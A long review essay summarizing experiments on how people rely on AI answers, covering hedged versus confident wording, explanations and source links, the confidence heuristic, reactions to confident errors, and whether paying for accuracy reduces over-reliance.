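Doubt expressed in the first person significantly lowered agreement with the AI, by 6 points, and raised accuracy, by 9, compared with the control group. Impersonal doubt had smaller, non-significant effects in the same directions. People without the AI did best, since nearly all of them searched the web and the AI was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time without seeing it, so much of the agreement in the other groups would have happened anyway.

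The control group, which saw the AI's answers unhedged, accepted 88.5% of the right ones and 67.0% of the wrong ones. People without the AI reached the same wrong answers only 35.3% of the time, so the unhedged answers nearly doubled that error. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that both kinds of doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers compared with the control group, without reducing acceptance of right ones.

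Part of the benefit seems to have extended to answers without a hedge. The first-person group accepted 56.4% of the wrong answers that had no hedge and 48.0% of those that had one, so more than half of the 19-point difference from the control group appeared even without a hedge. Seeing occasional hedges may have made people more careful about all the system's answers. The difference may also be due to chance, since each group had only about 100 people and the impersonal group, which accepted 67.2% of the unhedged wrong answers, showed no such effect.

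### First-person and impersonal doubt

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person doubt has the stronger effect, but their evidence is mixed. When they compared the two kinds of doubt directly, the only significant difference was in people's willingness to depend on the system. A hedge lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9% in the impersonal group and from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group, where the drop was not significant. A developer could reasonably test both kinds of doubt.

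Because participants were less willing to depend on the system when its answers included "I'm not sure", a company that adds the phrase to its chatbot's answers may lose users, even if those who stay make fewer mistakes. Participants in the first-person group were also more likely to blame the doubt on the system's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group).

Hedges had a less clear effect on whether participants checked the AI's answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. In both groups, they were less likely to say they had based their final answer on the AI's when the AI hedged. But they did not click the AI's links significantly more often when it hedged. The self-reports are also doubtful, since participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%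 of answers, while the software recorded a click for 31% to 35%. One participant explained that a link's title had been enough.

Two features of the design could affect the size of these results. The hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so readers had to work out whether some hedged answers meant yes or no. That could have lowered agreement even among people who weren't bothered by the AI's uncertainty. The researchers also removed 252 of 656 responses, mostly because the person couldn't recall which questions they had answered. This was reasonable because many responses seemed to come from bots or careless workers, but the people who remained were unusually attentive, and about nine in ten said they had noticed the hedges.

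### What readers infer about a model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Readers saw only the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

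The study had 301 participants, who judged 40 questions each for a flat $5 or $8. The researchers used exam questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia with a version of GPT-4o. They compared the two kinds of confidence on two measures:

- **Expected calibration error** is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are. The reader gives another 40 answers a 50% chance, and half of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.
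- **AUC** (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Readers also had a higher calibration error than the models did, and on the exam questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models.

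The size of that overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader who expected accuracy typical of an ordinary exam or quiz would have overestimated the models' accuracy even if they had read every explanation correctly. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because believing that a model is generally good doesn't affect how well someone ranks one answer against another.

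### Separating sure wording from length

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence wording and the explanation length of the model's answers separately. The wording was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and the explanation was long, short or absent. This made nine versions of each answer, and each participant saw one version per question.

Surer wording made readers more confident for every model and type of question. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A long answer can therefore seem more reliable even when its wording is no surer.

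The versions with explanations don't completely isolate the effect of confident wording, because a model sometimes added reasons for doubt when the researchers told it to sound unsure. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the answer was their velocity. The long, unsure explanation included the incorrect objection that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, so readers could react to that objection as well as to the unsure wording. The versions without explanations avoid this problem because they differ only in phrases such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

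The researchers then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination were both better with these responses than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, since no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. Such an assistant might help more, because people could learn to rely on its wording, as the calibrated group in the Marvin game did.

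UC Irvine (2025) reported that uncertainty phrasing can help users gauge accuracy, but matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help participants answer the exam questions more accurately. They could choose a different answer from the model's, but they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

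Although an answer with a 39% chance of being right is poor, accepting it was not over-reliance in the decision sense, because a guess had only a 33% chance. A good hedge helps only if the person has a better option, such as looking the answer up or leaving the question blank.

Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than the rest (AUC 0.600 versus 0.579).

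Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 participants play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with an assistant that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the assistant was accurate. Players can judge for themselves whether a suggested word fits a clue, so a moderate hedge may have led them to consider the suggestion rather than simply adopt or dismiss it. But a trust rating doesn't show whether people accepted the right suggestions, and players can't check a suggestion in a word game the way they could look up a fact.

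### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and links rather than confident phrasing. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions for a flat $3.75. A fictional assistant called Theta gave a one-sentence answer to each question, either alone or with an explanation, three links or both. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

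| What Theta provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often seemed natural. People's own judgment therefore misled them here, whereas their knowledge and searches helped them in the medical experiment.

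Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations increased reliance, with much of the increase coming from cases where the AI was wrong. The two studies differ on whether explanations raised acceptance more for right or wrong answers, but explanations did not reliably make people more selective in either study.

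Links made people more selective. They raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, which a general loss of trust can't explain. All the links led to real, mostly accurate pages, so fake or irrelevant sources might not have the same effect. Every participant also saw some answers without links, and several treated a missing link as a warning sign. That could have affected the comparison even for people who never opened a link.

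Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link. People who clicked a link under a wrong answer still accepted that answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect that those who clicked were already more suspicious. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants described their thinking aloud and clicked sources in 64% of tasks, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

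Some explanations contradicted their own answers. One of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that many people read the explanations closely enough to use them. But only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

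### Do hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Hedges mainly make people less likely to accept the model's answers. Whether this helps depends on which answers the model hedges and what else people know. The table compares hedges with the other changes, using figures from the two experiments by Kim and colleagues. For the medical experiment, it compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

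| Study | Paid for accuracy? | What varied | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | No | First-person doubt | −8.4 points (56.4% to 48.0%) | −3.0 points (92.2% to 89.2%) |
| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | No | Impersonal doubt | −15.2 points (67.2% to 52.0%) | −11.7 points (94.8% to 83.1%) |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | No | Explanation added to a bare answer | +4.6 points | +11.0 points |
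| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | No | Links added to a bare answer | −10.0 points | +6.2 points |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | No | Contradictory instead of consistent explanation | −13.6 points | Not tested |

Steyvers and colleagues and Xu and colleagues are not in the table because their main results are ratings and overall performance.

In the medical experiment, first-person doubt cut the odds of accepting a right answer from 11.8 to 8.3 and the odds of accepting a wrong one from 1.29 to 0.92, a fall of about 30% in both cases. This is what one would expect if the hedge simply made people slightly less willing to accept any answer. Hedges lowered the share of wrong answers accepted more than the share of right ones, but this doesn't show that they helped people tell the two apart. A hedge mostly changes the minds of people who are undecided, and fewer people were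 undecided about the right answers. Comparing odds takes account of this difference.

Even a general reduction in reliance can be useful when people have other evidence. The participants' own knowledge and searches had already made them confident about many right answers, so hedging reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. But accuracy was only about 2 points higher on hedged answers than on unhedged ones in the first-person group and about 1 point higher in the impersonal group, and neither difference was significant.

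A short calculation shows when a hedge is worth adding. Let w be the share of hedged answers that are wrong, a the fall in acceptance of wrong answers, and b the fall in acceptance of right ones. If a right answer earns g points, a wrong one loses l and declining earns 0, hedging raises the average score when:

- w × a × l > (1 − w) × b × g

The left side is the loss people avoid by rejecting wrong answers, and the right side is the gain they miss by rejecting right ones. Hedging is more worthwhile when the penalty for errors is larger or when the model places its hedges more accurately.

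*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much it matters which turns are hedged. In one condition, the researchers hedged only the turns the system got wrong. In another, the system hedged according to its own estimate of uncertainty, and 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong. The table compares acceptance of the same turns with and without these hedges.

| Turns | Accepted in the condition without hedges | Accepted in the condition with hedges |
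|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, hedged by the system | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged by the system | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, missed by the system and left unhedged | 56% | 62% |

When the researchers hedged only wrong turns, people accepted far fewer of them, and acceptance of right turns didn't fall significantly. When the system placed the hedges, it also hedged some right turns. Per 100 hedged turns, about 69 would be wrong and 31 right, and people would reject about 11 more of the wrong turns and about 12 more of the right ones. The system's hedges would therefore bring no overall improvement if rejecting a wrong turn gains as much as rejecting a right one loses.

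Without hedges, participants accepted the right turns in that group 30 points more often than the wrong ones. With the system's hedges, the gap shrank to 8 points. The hedge seems to have partly replaced their own judgment, which is the opposite of what a developer would want from a warning. The fall in acceptance of wrong turns was not statistically significant, so the balance of harm and benefit is uncertain, but the large fall in acceptance of right turns is a concern. Current models may not place hedges any better. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64% of the answers that models hedged without being asked to were wrong, compared with 40% of the rest.

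Hedging may also make people more likely to accept the errors that the system fails to hedge. People accepted these errors only 6 points more often than errors in the condition without hedges, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence. The difference may be chance, but it fits the Marvin experiments, where people relied on plain statements almost as much as on statements with strengtheners.

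More detailed warnings don't necessarily solve the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations stated in an answer and for the answer as a whole. Token-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Relation-level uncertainty led people to open fewer links and run fewer searches, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. People may take detailed uncertainty information as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

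### How people scrutinise answers in real conversations

Outside experiments, nobody asks people to judge an AI's answer or give a final decision. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined how people respond to AI answers without such prompts, using 489,283 pairs of an AI response and the user's next message from two large collections of conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the AI made a claim or recommendation that the user could check, and the user replied to it. An automated classifier labelled these replies as accepting (carrying on), checking ("What is your source?") or challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction).

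Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. When an answer's wording was uncertain, checking was 10% more likely relative to accepting, and challenging was 4% more likely. Applied to the average rate, this would raise the share of answers that people question from 28.7% to about 30%. When people asked for technical help, they checked hedged answers more but challenged them less, perhaps because "this might be the cause" leaves less to dispute.

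These correlations could be misleading in either direction. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would question the answer anyway. A user who silently discards a hedged answer or searches the web in another tab counts as accepting it. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong. One person reviewed samples of the classifier's labels and agreed with about nine in ten of those for checking and challenging, but the researchers didn't measure how many such replies the classifier missed.

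The small association therefore doesn't refute the experiments, which measured what people did with an answer and not just what they typed next. It does give reasons to expect weaker effects in everyday use. Uncertain wording appeared in 62% of the responses from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and people may discount hedges this common, as the bilingual participants seemed to do in Japanese. A hedge in an everyday reply may also be in the middle of several paragraphs, while the experiments usually put it in the opening words.

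The evidence that helped people most in the experiment with Theta was rare in the real conversations. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. When an answer mentions "research" without a link, the user has a reason to believe it but can't easily check it. Some links may have been lost when the platforms exported the conversations, so the true share of answers with links may be higher.

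Scrutiny also varied by task and conversation. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny had rates of about 71% or more. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a request for writing. People find out quickly when advice for fixing a computer fails, but they may never learn that an essay they asked for contains a wrong fact. The average effect of hedging on trivia or medical questions therefore can't predict how much it will help in each of these uses. A developer could measure this by adding hedges to a random half of the answers that a model is likely to get wrong, then recording whether users open sources, search or correct the error before using the answer.

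## Why a sure tone persuades, and whether seeing errors corrects it

People have good reason to notice how sure a speaker sounds. A colleague who says "I'm certain the meeting is at three" usually knows more about it than one who says "three, maybe". Psychologists call the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. According to Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, people are confident when they know they are right, and their confidence makes them persuasive. The heuristic misleads listeners when a speaker sounds sure without knowing. With AI, the harm therefore depends on how closely a chatbot's tone follows its accuracy, and on whether users find out when it is wrong.

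### The game-theoretic case

In 1995, Thomas and McFadyen used game theory to argue that following the more confident speaker can be the best policy for everyone. The argument has three premises about the speakers:

- They know how good their own information is.
- They want the listener to reach the right answer, because they share the result.
- They sound surer when their information is better.

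The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes* concludes that if listeners are also swayed in proportion to a speaker's confidence, everyone ends up believing the right answer. That is slightly too strong, since even the best-informed speaker can be wrong, but a small example shows why the policy works.

Suppose Mia and Tom are a quiz team with a shared prize, and they have to choose between Port Vila and Luganville. Mia's information gives her a 90% chance of being right about Port Vila, and Tom's gives him a 60% chance of being right about Luganville. If they started with no preference and got their information independently, the combined odds are:

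- odds in favour of Port Vila = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 6

Port Vila therefore has a 6 in 7 chance (86%) of being right. The same calculation for any other pair of probabilities shows that the person with the higher probability is more likely to be right, so the team should follow whoever is surer.

Tom gains nothing by exaggerating. If he said "I'm certain", the team might choose Luganville, which has a 14% chance of being right, and he and Mia would probably lose the prize. This is an equilibrium because neither of them can do better by changing how sure they sound or by ignoring how sure the other sounds. But if Tom earned a bonus whenever the team used his answer, he would have a reason to sound certain about everything, and Mia would have to ignore his tone.

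Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic with pairs of people who had the same financial interest in identifying a target. Only one member of each pair had strong information about it, and the two conferred before deciding. The results supported the heuristic when the targets were faces, and the effect was much larger when they were geometric shapes. Confidence was a useful guide here, but the experimenters had aligned the partners' interests.

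A chatbot only partly meets the premises. A model's internal probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones, but Steyvers and colleagues found that most of that information doesn't reach people who read the model's ordinary explanations.

Shared interests are harder to assess. A chatbot loses no prize when its user is wrong. The company that makes it wants accurate answers, because it can lose customers over errors, but it also wants answers that people like. In *REL-A.I.*, participants were more willing to return to the agent that sounded confident. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2018) raise a similar problem with politicians, whose confidence may reveal only what they want voters to believe.

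### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that certain stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser made the same predictions but was 15 percentage points surer, saying 80%, for example, when the moderate one said 65%. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser.

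The students also saw what happened to each stock, but Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, give several reasons to doubt that the result shows feedback doesn't correct a preference for overconfidence. The students apparently had no money at stake, and a gap of 15 points may have been too small for anyone to notice that the extreme adviser was overconfident. Both advisers also got the direction right for 18 of the 24 stocks, which made the extreme one look better most of the time.

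Suppose the moderate adviser always said 75% and the extreme one always said 90%. The extreme adviser's figure would be closer to the outcome for 18 stocks and further from it for 6. The moderate adviser would have the lower average squared error, but only slightly, at 0.19 against 0.21. A student would have to keep careful records to discover that.

Confident errors damage a speaker's credibility more when they are easy to see. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had students read about a trial witness who was either absolutely sure or admitted to some doubt. In half the transcripts, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the sure witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

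*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment in which students read two witnesses' conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the more confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the less confident one more credible. The experiment had only 48 students for four versions of the transcript, but a second experiment with 103 people found the same reversal.

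MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how the two are related for that speaker. Using such evidence takes some sophistication. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults gave less credit to speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy, while children of five and six considered confidence and accuracy but not whether the two matched.

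### When checking is free, costly or impossible

Sah and colleagues suspected that the findings on overconfident advisers differed because some experiments made the advisers' accuracy easier to judge than others did. They asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each estimate, participants saw a suggestion from a fictional adviser and could revise their answer. They were told that the adviser had seen a full-length picture. Accurate estimates earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. At each confidence level, some advisers were right every time and others were wrong every time.

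In the first study, 184 participants saw the true weight after each of the first five photographs. The adviser who was confident and wrong got the lowest credibility rating, at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the one who was unsure and wrong. For five more photographs, participants received advice without a confidence figure and did not see the true weight. They moved their estimates 84% of the way towards the advice if their adviser had been right earlier and 54% if the adviser had been wrong. How confident the adviser had sounded made no significant difference to how far they moved.

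The advice on those last five photographs was always correct, so people who had seen earlier errors lost accuracy by following it less. They had no way of knowing this, and their caution was sensible after five errors in a row, so it counts as under-reliance only when judged by the outcome.

The second study varied the feedback. Some of its 377 participants learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, some did not, and others could buy this information for one ticket per photograph. A perfect estimate earned two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, where 1 means adopting it completely.

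| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, people followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones (0.82 versus 0.53), but without feedback they followed the confident ones. When they had to give up a ticket to get feedback, they could have learned which advisers were accurate, but on the whole they still followed the confident ones.

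Participants bought feedback about once on average, which was not necessarily a mistake. It arrived after their final estimate for each photograph, so it could help only with later ones, and paying for one early check and then stopping would have been reasonable. It is more worrying that they bought feedback 1.58 times out of 5 when their adviser was unsure, but only 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Confident advisers therefore made participants less likely to discover that the confidence was unjustified. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers likewise reported searching the web less often for the answers without them.

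People who never bought feedback gave their advisers low credibility ratings, yet they moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advice and 0.42 towards unsure advice. Because they chose not to buy feedback, they may differ from people who bought it in ways other than what they knew. Their ratings would still have been a poor guide to how much a confident tone influenced them.

### Unsure advice and unsure advisers

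Whether people hold doubt against an adviser depends on how the adviser expresses it, as Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom forecast sports games on the day of play, with advice based on betting markets. A blog post by an economist, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the ratings for different wordings:

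| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with "The Chicago Cubs will win the game" |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Better |
| "I am X% confident that…" | The same |
| "…will probably win the game" | Worse |

Participants also gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure but". When they had to choose between an adviser who stated a winner outright and one who gave an approximate chance, more than 80% chose the second adviser. They were no less likely to follow the uncertain advice in their own paid forecasts.

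These results may not apply to questions of fact. Nobody knows who will win a baseball game, so an adviser who says "57%" seems to understand the odds. But an adviser could know the capital of Vanuatu, so saying "there's a 57% chance it's Port Vila" reveals a gap in their knowledge. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, describes a related distinction between uncertainty inherent in the situation and uncertainty that the AI introduces. Gaertig and Simmons mostly tested the first kind, but most of a chatbot's hedges on trivia express the second, and people may be less forgiving of those.

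In a later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, the same researchers (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) had 17,615 participants make forecasts in 12 studies, with bonuses for accuracy. In 10 of the studies, the advice came from a statistical model. Some participants saw only its best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In every study but one, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

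A developer could therefore show this kind of uncertainty without making people less willing to use the advice. For the same reason, a range may be a poor warning. Its effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice, which suggests that it can also make people more willing to follow bad forecasts.

Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seems to justify it. Advisers could appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more between predictions. A chatbot that sounds equally sure about everything lacks this variation, so these listeners can't use it to judge the chatbot's expertise.

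### Betting on an AI after confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tracked how people reacted to an AI's confidence over 60 questions (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023). For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then saw the result. The questions were about invented facts because participants given real trivia had looked up the answers to earn more.

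On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The main comparison had three groups:

- **Control:** all 60 questions were ordinary.
- **Confidently wrong:** after 10 ordinary questions, the AI gave five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence. The last 45 questions were ordinary.
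- **Unconfidently right:** the five answers in the middle were right, with 10% to 40% confidence.

The percentages shown with the ordinary questions didn't match how often the answers were right, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call these questions calibrated. Every ordinary answer shown above 55% was right, and every one below 45% was wrong. Someone who judged all answers at 45% or more to be right would be correct about 91% of the time. The control group was correct 89% of the time, so they had learned to read the display almost as well as anyone could.

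The confidently wrong group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and made correct judgments 78% of the time. In a separate analysis comparing each person's bets before and after the errors, the drop was 1.4 cents. Unconfidently right answers also lowered bets, but by much less. The gap in earnings was smaller. After the middle phase, participants earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 in the unconfidently right group and 4.0 in the confidently wrong group.

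In the Marvin game, players recovered from underconfident wording but not from overconfident wording. The scoring probably doesn't explain all of this difference. Marvin players lost a point only when they believed a confident error, but players in the betting study lost their whole bet if they misjudged an answer in either direction, and confident errors still lowered bets more.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The table lists earnings from question 19 onwards, when the errors were over or about to end.

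| Confident errors in a row | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | $1.47 |
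| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | $1.18 |

After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged the AI's answers about as well as the control group did, but their bets hadn't recovered at all. A single error had no significant effect on bets. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

The slow recovery seems more reasonable given the answers participants had seen. By question 15, someone in the five-error group had seen five wrong answers shown at 70% or more and, on average, two or three right ones. By question 60, they had seen about 14 right and 5 wrong, or 74% right. Someone who weighed all these answers equally would still have trusted high percentages less than someone in the control group, who had never seen a high-percentage answer turn out wrong.

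But weighting those answers equally wasn't the best policy, because the last 12 or so had all been right. And with even-money bets, betting the full 10 cents is the best choice on average even when an answer is 74% likely to be right. The participants' caution was understandable, but it cost them money.

### How distrust spreads

People still bet less after question 15, even though the display had become reliable again, which is one way that confident errors make good answers less useful. Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics, labelled each question by type and made the AI confidently wrong about only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other, where the AI had made no such errors.

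Some carry-over of distrust makes sense, since the same system produced both sets of answers and a fault that affects one could affect the other. It becomes a problem when a model is much better at some subjects than others. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a legal citation may then ignore its sound advice about a spreadsheet.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict each bet. A model given only the AI's current confidence was off by 2.9 cents on average, and one that also had the participant's history was off by 2.0 cents. The most useful part of that history was the participant's average bet so far. That average reflects both what participants had learned about the AI and how bold or cautious they were to begin with, so the improvement isn't all due to experience.

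The AI in these experiments stated its confidence in numbers, and its errors came in an unbroken run, which would be unusual for a real chatbot. Participants also answered all 60 questions in one sitting. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use such systems in bursts and a gap of days might soften the reaction. Participants' bets also measured how sure they were of their own verdict, including the verdict that the AI was wrong, so a low bet could reflect either distrust of the AI or confusion about the display.

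### Feedback in everyday use

The experiments suggest that people rely on confidence when they have nothing else to go on, and on accuracy when they can see it at no cost. After several obvious confident errors, they may become too cautious. People need not be gullible to behave this way. Everyday chatbot use is much closer to the conditions where feedback was absent or costly. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Vanuatu out of curiosity may never learn that its answer, Luganville, was wrong.

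Missing feedback also distorts what people learn. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 confident answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user discovers only 2 of the errors. If the user assumes the other 98 answers were right, the chatbot will seem to be 98% accurate instead of 80%.

Checking confident answers less often than hedged ones also distorts what users learn from errors. Imagine that the chatbot also gives 100 hedged answers, and that 30 answers of each kind are wrong, so its tone doesn't indicate accuracy. If a user checks at the rates in Sah and colleagues' costly condition, about 13% for confident advice and 32% for unsure advice, they will find about 4 errors among the confident answers and 9 or 10 among the hedged ones. They could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the chatbot's confident answers are more accurate.

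Immediate feedback may not be enough to correct over-reliance when the AI also gives reasons for its answers. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had just seen the assistant be wrong four times in a row still adopted its next answer more often than chance would explain. The advisers in Sah and colleagues' study gave only a number, so people had little to consider except the adviser's record and confidence. A chatbot's reasons can seem convincing in themselves, even to someone who remembers that its last few answers were wrong.

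A company could give users some of the missing feedback by telling them how often its model's confident answers are right. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that this would improve an accurate system's reputation, since people rated the confident, accurate adviser at 4.41 when they could see its record and 3.54 when they couldn't. They followed its advice about equally in both conditions (0.84 and 0.89), so publishing the figure would not increase reliance much. If a model makes many confident errors, users would benefit more from seeing the figure, but publishing it would also do the company more harm.

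## Whether paying for accuracy reduces over-reliance

People may accept an AI's wrong answer because checking it takes effort and they lose nothing by being wrong. If so, paying them for accuracy should make them more careful. Three groups of researchers published experiments on this in 2026. One paid a bonus for solving problems without the AI, another deducted money for wrong answers, and a third combined a reward with feedback. Each incentive changed how people used the AI, but many participants still accepted its wrong answers.

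### How effort changes the best choice

Under one rule, people go with whichever answer is more likely to be right, the AI's or their own. This rule doesn't account for the effort of working out their own answer. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein and colleagues include this effort, building on a model by Bansal and colleagues.

Suppose a right answer earns g, a wrong one loses l, and solving the problem takes effort that the person values at e. If the AI's answer has probability p of being right and the person's own has probability h, then:

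- expected payoff of accepting = p × g − (1 − p) × l
- expected payoff of solving = h × g − (1 − h) × l − e

Accepting is at least as good as solving when (p − h) × (g + l) is no lower than −e. So the rule is:

- accept when p ≥ h − e ÷ (g + l)

If accepting the AI's answer saves any effort, the threshold falls below h, so a rational person may accept answers from an AI they know is less accurate than they are.

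For example, suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and a participant would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem. If they would be right 70% of the time alone, they should accept any answer with at least a 53% chance of being right (0.7 − 1/6). Accepting an AI answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 3.6 pence on average. Solving the problem earns 4.2 pence on average, or 3.2 after subtracting 1 penny for the effort.

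A penalty can reverse this choice. If a wrong answer costs 6 pence, the threshold rises to 62% and solving becomes slightly better than accepting, at 1.4 pence compared with 1.2. This happens only because solving takes effort, which matters less when the stakes are larger.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, b, for people who solve the problem themselves and get it right. The rule then becomes:

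- accept when p ≥ h + (h × b − e) ÷ (g + l)

The part after h is zero when b = e ÷ h, which in the example is a bonus of about 1.4 pence. Solving then earns 4.2 pence after subtracting the effort, and the threshold returns to 70%. A larger bonus would raise the threshold above 70%, and participants would solve some problems themselves that the AI was more likely than they were to get right.

The right bonus is hard to set because e and h differ between people and between problems, and an employer can't observe either directly.

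### Is it a mistake to save effort?

Holstein and colleagues call accepting the less accurate answer over-reliance. If effort counts as part of the payoff, it isn't over-reliance in the decision sense, because the participant in the example would be 0.4 pence worse off by solving the task. If nobody else cares about the answer, a bonus that persuades the participant to solve the task only makes them put in a penny's worth of effort to gain 0.6 pence.

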